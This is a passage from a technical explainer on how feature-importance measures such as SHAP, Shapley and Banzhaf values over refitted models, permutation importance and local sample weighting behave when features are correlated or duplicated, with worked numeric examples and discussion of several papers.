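Stability alone can't show that averaging gives better scores, since an alphabetical ranking would also be perfectly stable. Caraker and colleagues also report accuracy in their simulations, measured as the rank correlation between estimated and true scores. At a feature correlation of 0.9, accuracy is 0.988 for both DASH and seed averaging and 0.978 for one tuned model. However, they define each feature's true score as an equal share of its group's coefficient, so a method that spreads credit evenly scores well by definition, as they acknowledge.

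That advantage disappears in their two-feature experiment, where only A affects the target and B is correlated with A. At a correlation of 0.9, one tuned model gave B 6.8% of the credit, seed averaging gave it 7.4%, and DASH gave it 8.9%. The share DASH gave B was 4.6% at a correlation of 0.5 and 17.3% at 0.95.

DASH's column sampling probably explains much of this, because it forces some trees to use B. At higher correlations B is a better substitute for A, so later trees have less to correct. Whether 8.9% is too much depends on what the score is meant to measure. Any value above zero is wrong as a measure of B's causal effect, but a measure of how much models rely on B can reasonably be above zero, because B predicts the target when A is missing.

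Averaged scores also do not describe the single model that a company uses. SHAP values are linear in the model, so if several models share a background sample, averaging their SHAP values gives the SHAP values of their average prediction. In the house example, the score of 2.25 for feet correctly describes the average of the metres and feet models, but if the company uses only the metres model, feet has no effect on the predictions.

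If retraining keeps reversing the order of income and debt-to-income ratio, *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests telling a rejected borrower that the two are jointly the main risk factors. But if the lender's model uses only income, that explanation describes models that did not make the decision. Caraker and colleagues recommend documenting the deployed model's ranking alongside the average across models.

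### Why new seeds do not undo column order

Averaging over models cancels an arbitrary choice only if the choice varies between them. With XGBoost's default sampling settings, averaging 1,000 house models with different seeds gives metres 4.5 and feet 0, the same as a single model. *The Attribution Impossibility* says that users who train without row sampling will get a reproducible ranking until they change the pipeline. Moving a column could be enough to change the ranking.

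With column sampling, averaging more models brings the first copy's share of the credit closer to its expected value of $1/(2-r)$ rather than to one half. If DASH's seven sampling fractions were equally common among the chosen models, the first copy would get about 58% and the second about 42%.

A direct remedy is to shuffle the columns before training each model and then match the scores back to the original names. Without column sampling, one copy still gets all the credit in each model, so feet's average share over $M$ models varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt M$ percentage points, or 10 points with 25 models. Training each model twice, with the columns reversed the second time, gives each of two identical copies exactly half the credit. Reversal isn't enough for three copies, because the middle one never comes first.

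The same approach works for near-duplicate features that still tie at most splits. When ties are rare, the models need another source of variation, such as different training rows.

### Scoring a group instead of its members

Explainable boosting machines handle correlated features within a single model. They add up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting shared signal evenly between highly correlated features as a design choice. Training visits the features in turn and fits a small tree to each, so they do not compete for each split.

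If each visit fits a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining signal, the first of two exact copies gets $\eta$ of the signal left at the start of each round and the second gets $\eta(1-\eta)$. The first copy's share of the total is therefore $1/(2-\eta)$, which is 50.3% at a learning rate of 0.01 but 59% at 0.3. The near-equal split comes from taking small steps in rotation, so it reflects the learner as much as XGBoost's choice of one column does. Bosschieter and colleagues mention another additive method, GRAND-SLAMIN', as an example of the opposite approach, which gives one feature all the shared signal.

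To measure the shared signal itself, they add up the contributions of a group $G$ in each row before taking absolute values. In an additive model these contributions equal interventional SHAP values, so the same formula extends naturally to boosted trees:

$$I_G=\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{j\in G}\phi_j^{(r)}\right|$$

The metres model, the feet model and the average of the two all give floor area a group score of 4.5. In general, if retraining moves credit within a group but barely changes the predictions, the group score barely changes. When A and B have a correlation of 0.9, replacing the model $A$ with $(A+B)/2$ reduces A's share of the credit from 100% to 50%, but the group score falls by only 2.5%.

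Bosschieter and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a million rows, where the target depended on only one of two features. As the correlation between the features rose to 1, the other feature's score grew from almost nothing to half the total, while the group score stayed constant.

Grouping features can also reveal signals that individual rankings obscure. In data from 1,396 visits by adolescents, Bosschieter and colleagues predicted a measure of depressive symptoms from 154 features in nine groups. Life events and trauma was the most important group, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Many of its features were highly correlated, so the importance was spread across them. A high score didn't make a group necessary, because a model trained on the top three groups predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine.

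Adding the contributions of grouped features can hide effects in opposite directions. If a model predicts $A-B$ and $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.9, the group score is only 45% of either feature's own score, because the two contributions nearly cancel in most rows. Bosschieter and colleagues give the example of age, which raises the risk of a disease, and medication, which lowers it but is more common among older patients. They suggest comparing each group's score with the score for all features together. For a model of $A-B$ alone, that comparison gives 100%, which is correct because the pair determines every prediction.

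A group score also doesn't show which of its features the model uses. That doesn't affect how well floor area predicts the price, but it matters if a clerk enters one column incorrectly or the law forbids a lender from using one of the features. Those cases still require the deployed model's individual scores.

### How the choice of groups affects the ranking

Larger groups tend to rank higher when their members carry different information. Ten independent contributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a combined standard deviation of 3.2, so together they outrank a single feature with a standard deviation of 3. Adding useful features raises a group's score, although Bosschieter and colleagues correctly note that adding useless ones does not. In their study of 105,336 hip-replacement patients, a group of neighbourhood variables, including income, education and internet access, had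 about eight times the importance of race in predicting death within 90 days. Part of that gap may reflect how many different things the group covers.

Averaging over a group's members avoids favouring larger groups but penalises duplicates. *GRASP* (Luo, Li and Cao, 2026), a method for selecting medical features, defines a group's score as the mean of its members' global SHAP importance. In the metres model, floor area would get $(4.5+0)/2$, or 2.25. Adding a third copy that the model didn't use would reduce this to 1.5 without changing the model or its predictions.

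The scores can also depend on whether features are grouped before or after the SHAP calculation. In the fever example, adding a second, identical cough column raised fever's conditional score from 30 to 33.3. Treating the two cough columns as a single player from the start restores the original 30 points each for fever and cough, but the analyst has to know the groups in advance.

Correlation thresholds don't always identify sensible groups. For example, feature B can have a correlation of 0.7 with both A and C while A and C have no correlation with each other. Linking every pair above a threshold of 0.5 then puts all three in one group, although A and C carry separate information. A threshold of 0.8 leaves all three separate, so retraining can again move credit between B and the other two.

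## Can importance be measured without relying on one fitted model?

Another way to score features is to remove columns, train a new model on the rest and see how much the error rises. This avoids having to choose groups in advance. In the four-house example, the error rises only when both area columns are gone.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects of removing different sets. SHAP fills in values for the removed features and measures the change in one prediction. Refitting methods instead train a separate model for each set of features and compare the models' errors.

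### Four ways to score the same refits

Let $v(S)$ be how much the best possible predictor using only the features in $S$ reduces expected squared error, compared with always predicting the average. Suppose the target is $y=A+C$, where $A$ and $C$ are independent and each have variance 1, and $B$ is an exact copy of $A$. Then $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains only $C$, only $A$, only $B$, or just $A$ and $B$. It is 2 if $S$ contains $C$ and at least one of $A$ and $B$.

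Leaving one feature out measures how much $v$ falls when that feature is missing from the full set. Scoring each feature alone uses $v(\{j\})$. The Shapley value adds the features one at a time and averages feature $j$'s gain over every order. The Banzhaf value averages that gain over every subset of the other features, with equal weight on each subset:

$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{2^{M-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni j}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

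where $M$ is the number of features. For $A$, the subsets of the other features are the empty set, $\{B\}$, $\{C\}$ and $\{B,C\}$, and the gains are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so its Banzhaf value is 0.5.

| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

All four measures give $A$ and $B$ the same score. XGBoost would still break ties by column order in a model trained on both, but this doesn't affect the scores, because models trained on $A$, on $B$ or on both make the same predictions.

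Leave-one-out scores mislead an analyst who uses them to discard several features at once. Dropping both $A$ and $B$ because each scores zero would lose half of the signal. Scoring each feature alone gives zero to features that matter only in combination, as in the earlier example where the target is 1 when exactly one of two binary columns is 1.

### What happens with more copies

Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for two identical features but not for more. With $m$ identical features, each one adds something only if none of the others is already present. A given feature comes first in a random order with probability $1/m$, so its Shapley value is $1/m$. Each of the other $m-1$ features is absent from a random subset with probability one half, so the given feature's Banzhaf value is $1/2^{m-1}$.

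| Identical features | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each | Banzhaf, all copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

$C$ keeps a score of 1 throughout. The two signals affect the target equally, but with ten copies of $A$, the Banzhaf value of $C$ is 51 times that of all the copies combined, so a much-copied signal looks unimportant.

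In some applications this is an advantage. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, consider markets where people are paid for contributing data and might copy it to earn more. If two sellers hold the same data, each has a Shapley value of one half, but a seller who adds a copy gets two thirds. Under Banzhaf values, that seller's total stays at one half, and further copies reduce it. But a table that records floor area twice isn't trying to gain anything by it, so there is no reason to penalise floor area for the duplication.

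Shapley values can push an important feature down the ranking when the data contains copies of it. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three binary features, where the target requires $f_1$ and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$. With mutual information as the measure of predictive power, the Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Adding three more copies of $f_1$ lowers its score to 0.15 per copy and raises $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18 each, though the total does not shrink. Similarly, a scientist who suspected one biological mechanism and measured many proteins related to it would make each of those proteins look less important.

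*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) argues that a score meant to explain data should not change when someone duplicates a feature, and neither should the scores of the other features. Catav and colleagues' own measure meets this requirement by taking the largest gain instead of an average:

$$I_j=\max_{S}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

It gives $A$, $B$ and $C$ a score of 1 each, however many copies there are. Unlike the score for each feature alone, it also gives full credit to features that matter only in combination. But the scores can add up to more than the total predictive power, and they are hard to estimate from limited data. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so even an irrelevant feature can get a positive score.

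### Estimating importance in the population

*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM) as a feature's Shapley value when $v$ uses the best possible predictor for each set of features. Its true value depends on the population and the chosen measure of accuracy, but not on any learner.

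An exact calculation for 37 features would require training about 137 billion models. Williamson and Feng instead draw random sets of features, favouring very small and very large ones as the Shapley formula does. They train a model for each distinct set and estimate the scores by weighted regression. Their confidence intervals account for sampling both the rows and the feature sets.

They applied SPVIM to 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features, predicting death in hospital. It needed models for only 119 distinct feature sets and took two hours. They ran it once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.71 for SPVIM, meaning that about one pair of features in seven changed order between the two learners, and 0.37 for global SHAP importance, where almost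 one pair in three did.

The low agreement between SHAP rankings isn't necessarily an error, since two models can rely on different features. SPVIM estimates also varied with the learner. The highest-ranked feature was the mean score on a scale of consciousness when the estimates used trees, and the maximum score on the same scale when they used neural networks. The confidence intervals were wide.

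Refitting removes a learner's arbitrary choice between copies but not its other limitations. In a simulation, Williamson and Feng used boosted trees with one split each, which was harmless because their target was a sum of separate effects. But in the example with two binary columns, such trees would fail to learn the target at every refit, and both features would score about zero.

SAGE, a related measure, keeps one model instead of refitting. *Explaining by Removing* describes it as filling in missing features from their conditional distribution and using Shapley values to divide the reduction in error among the features. If the model is the best possible predictor under squared error, averaging its predictions over the missing features gives the same result as refitting without them. SAGE would also give feet half the credit in the metres model. SAGE and SPVIM can differ if the model or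 the estimate of the conditional distribution is poor.

SPVIM also measures something different from the usual SHAP score, so it is not a more stable estimate of that score. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) points out that the SPVIM approach covers quantities such as $R^2$ and classification accuracy, but not SHAP values. In the earlier example of a raw sum of features with widths of 1, 10 and 0.1, the feature of width 1 has 9% of the global SHAP importance but only 1% of the reduction in squared error, because that reduction grows with the square of the width.

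### Howso's contributions

Hazard and colleagues, who reported the LightGBM column-order experiment, propose two measures based on Banzhaf values. Their nearest-neighbour predictor averages the targets of similar past cases, so removing a feature only requires searching again without it. Let $f_S(x)$ be the prediction from the features in $S$. The absolute prediction contribution and the accuracy contribution of feature $j$ are

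$$\text{PC}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl|f_{S\cup\{j\}}(x)-f_S(x)\bigr|$$

$$\text{AC}_j=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl|f_S(x)-y\bigr|-\bigl|f_{S\cup\{j\}}(x)-y\bigr|\Bigr]$$

where the averages run over cases and over random subsets $S$ of the other features. The first shows how far adding the feature moves the prediction, and the second how much it reduces the error. As with SHAP, a feature that moves predictions in the wrong direction still gets a positive prediction contribution. Its accuracy contribution can be negative.

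If $A$ and $C$ are normally distributed and the predictor is ideal, the prediction contributions in the three-feature example are 0.40 for each copy and 0.80 for $C$. The accuracy contributions are 0.28 for each copy and 0.68 for $C$. Without $B$, $A$ and $C$ would each have an accuracy contribution of 0.56, so adding $B$ makes $C$ look more important even though $B$ contains nothing new. This happens because learning $C$ reduces the absolute error more when $A$'s signal is already known, and a random subset is more likely to include that signal when there are two copies of it.

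Hazard and colleagues describe Banzhaf values as a more robust alternative to SHAP, citing work by Karczmarz and others. In an earlier paper, *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) show that this robustness can mean less sensitivity to rounding errors. On fitted tree models, Banzhaf values were less affected by these errors than Shapley values and faster to compute. The two methods ranked the top 20 features in the same order in three of the four data sets.

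Despite both advantages, the Banzhaf value of feet is still zero if the model never splits on feet, because those calculations use one fitted model and path-dependent expectations. Howso's measures assign importance to both copies because they remove columns and predict again. Shapley values computed that way would also assign importance to both.

### Does removing features eliminate inductive bias?

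Hazard and colleagues claim that their feature contributions are "a ground truth of feature importance", equivalent to removing a feature and retraining, and that this eliminates inductive bias. Their method removes one source of bias, since the similarity between two cases doesn't depend on column order. But any predictor that generalises to new cases needs an inductive bias, and theirs has several.

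One is its measure of distance. The basic version divides the difference in each feature by an estimate of that feature's uncertainty, then adds up the results. It also smooths small differences, which raises the weight of a past case that differs by one unit of uncertainty in a single feature from 37% to 79% of the weight of an exact match. The data alone do not determine either figure, and changing the weights can change both the predictions and the contributions.

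Another is how much weight the distance gives each feature, which matters when some features are copies of others. Suppose one past house differs from a new one by 1 unit in $A$, and another differs by 1.5 units in $C$. The first is nearer if the distance uses only $A$ and $C$. If the distance also includes $B$, the copy of $A$, at full weight, the first house's distance doubles to 2 and the second becomes nearer. Duplicating a column would change the predictions without adding any information.

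Howso's feature weights are meant to prevent this. In Hazard and colleagues' example, the target is the sum of two features, each with a weight of one half. If the second feature appears as ten identical copies, each copy should get a weight of one twentieth. If a search leaves out some copies, the software moves their weight to the remaining ones. The equal treatment of copies is therefore partly a design choice. Hazard and colleagues call the redistribution of weight an approximation and say it is imperfect in complex cases, so removing a feature from a search isn't always the same as refitting the predictor without it.

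They also say that some data sets are sensitive to the starting values used to calculate the weights and uncertainties. A separate mode for predicting a single target searches over several distance formulas and numbers of neighbours. The contributions are best understood as what features add to Howso's own predictor. They may come close to the features' importance in the population if that predictor suits the data.

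### The remove-and-retrain test

Hazard and colleagues compared their measures with SHAP using a test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). The test removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. A better ranking should cause a larger loss.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph. The original network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 64%. Most of the drop therefore came from showing the original network unfamiliar images rather than from the loss of information.

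Hazard and colleagues retrained XGBoost on two data sets. For the diabetes data, which have ten features, the mean absolute error rose by these amounts:

| Features removed | Prediction contributions | Accuracy contributions | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 18.0% | 13.6% |

Prediction contributions did best when half of the features were removed, but these figures are medians over only three random seeds, with no tuning or measure of uncertainty. All three methods gave identical results when two features were removed, which suggests that they removed the same two.

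On the Breast Cancer dataset, removing half of the 30 features reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points for every method. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 114 patients, where one patient accounts for 0.9 points, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about which ranking is better.

Redundant features make the test harder to interpret. Suppose the target is $A+0.6C$ and $B$ is again a copy of $A$. A boosted model that ignores $B$ gives the SHAP ranking $A$, $C$, $B$. Removing the top two leaves $B$, so the squared error rises by only 0.36. The refitted Shapley values are 0.5 for $A$ and $B$ each and 0.36 for $C$. Removing their top two, $A$ and $B$, raises the error by 1.

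The refitted Shapley values do better here because they rank the copies next to each other. With five copies in total, each would score 0.2 and $C$ would come first. Removing the top two would then raise the error by 0.36, the same as with SHAP. Scoring each feature alone would put all five copies ahead of $C$, and removing two of them would not raise the error. The result therefore depends on the number of copies and the number of features removed, and it doesn't show whether the individual scores are right.

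Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They recommend testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop, which is easy to miss with only three levels. They also warn that if the original model does not use some inputs, the test should hide those inputs before retraining. Otherwise the new model can use them, as with feet in the house data. Hazard and colleagues do not report doing this.

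*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise concludes that ranking explanation methods by this test alone can mislead, because the results partly reflect the structure of the data. The diabetes result is modest evidence that Howso's rankings can find useful sets of features, but not that Howso lacks inductive bias.

### Conditional permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much a fitted model's error rises, so it requires no retraining. The conditional version shuffles a column only among rows with similar values of the other features, which avoids most impossible combinations of values.

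For a model that predicts $y=A+C$ perfectly and ignores $B$, ordinary permutation raises the squared error by 2 for $A$, 0 for $B$ and 2 for $C$. Conditional permutation raises it by 0, 0 and 2. The increase for $A$ is 0 because rows with the same value of $B$ also have the same value of $A$, so shuffling $A$ among those rows changes nothing.

Conditional permutation therefore gives both copies a score of zero. Like leaving one feature out, it measures what a feature adds to the others. If $B$ is an imperfect copy of $A$, with a correlation of 0.9, and the variables are normally distributed, $A$ scores 0.38 and $C$ still scores 2, although both have the same effect on the target.

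Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, also object that a modified permutation importance for random forests corrects the scores only after training. If correlation has led the trees to split on the wrong features, the corrected scores may still miss the right ones.

### When noise features outrank real ones

Fröhlich and colleagues show that correlation between features can badly mislead a learner. They simulated 1,000 rows in which the target was $X_1+X_2$ plus noise and three other features had no effect on it. $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair of features had a correlation of 0.8. Averaged over 1,000 runs, a random forest's split-based importance ranked all three irrelevant features above $X_1$ and $X_2$. When every pair had a correlation of 0.8, $X_1$ and $X_2$ ranked first.

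The covariances with the target explain the difference. A real feature's covariance is 1.5, with 1 from its own effect and 0.5 from the other real feature. A noise feature's covariance is 1.6, with 0.8 from each real feature, so it is the better predictor on its own. When all the correlations are 0.8, a real feature's covariance is 1.8, which is higher than the noise feature's 1.6.

Refitting doesn't necessarily correct this. With ideal predictors, the four measures give these scores in the first case:

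| Measure | Each real feature | Each noise feature |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0.04 | 0 |
| Each alone | 2.25 | 2.56 |
| Shapley | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Banzhaf | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Only leaving out one feature at a time ranks the real features first, and the margin would be hard to detect in a small sample. The other rankings are right about prediction, since a noise feature is the best choice for someone who can measure only one, but they are a poor guide to which features generate the target.

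Local sample weighting, the method proposed by Fröhlich and colleagues, changes the training itself. Before scoring a split on a feature, it weights the rows so that the feature is unrelated to the others. Each row's weight is

$$w=\frac{p(x_j)}{p(x_j\mid x_{-j})}$$

where $x_j$ is the row's value of the feature, $x_{-j}$ stands for its other features, and $p$ is a probability density. Rows in which the feature has an unusual value, given the others, count for more. With ideal weights in the example, a real feature's covariance with the target becomes 1 and a noise feature's becomes 0, so the learner no longer prefers the noise.

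The weights reduce the amount of usable data. For two normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size, as a fraction of the rows, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}{1-\rho^2}$$

The effective sample size is 88% of the actual sample at a correlation of 0.3 and 55% at 0.45, but it falls to zero at 0.5, where the variance of the weights becomes infinite. At higher correlations, a few rows dominate the calculation. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum effective sample size. A lower minimum removes more of the dependence between features but tends to make predictions worse.

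In the paper's simulations with random forests and neural networks, the method consistently improved the importance scores. The simulations did not include boosted trees. The method also can't separate exact copies, because when $A$ and $B$ are equal in every row, no choice of weights can make them independent.

### Which measure answers which question

Catav and colleagues distinguish an engineer, who wants to understand a particular model, from a scientist, who uses models to study a disease. Within each of these aims, the right measure depends on the decision:

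| Question | Measure | Scores for metres and feet |
|---|---|---|
| Which column affects this model's predictions? | Interventional SHAP on that model | Metres gets everything if the model uses only metres |
| Is it safe to drop this one column? | Leave one out | Both zero |
| How well does this column predict by itself? | Each alone | Both full credit |
| How should the total predictive power be divided? | Shapley values over refitted models | Half each |
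| How much does this column add to a random subset of the others? | Banzhaf values over refitted models | Half each, but far less with many copies |
| What is the most this column can add to any set of the others? | Catav and colleagues' maximum gain | Both full credit |
| Does this column have an effect separate from the others? | Local sample weighting | Cannot tell exact copies apart |
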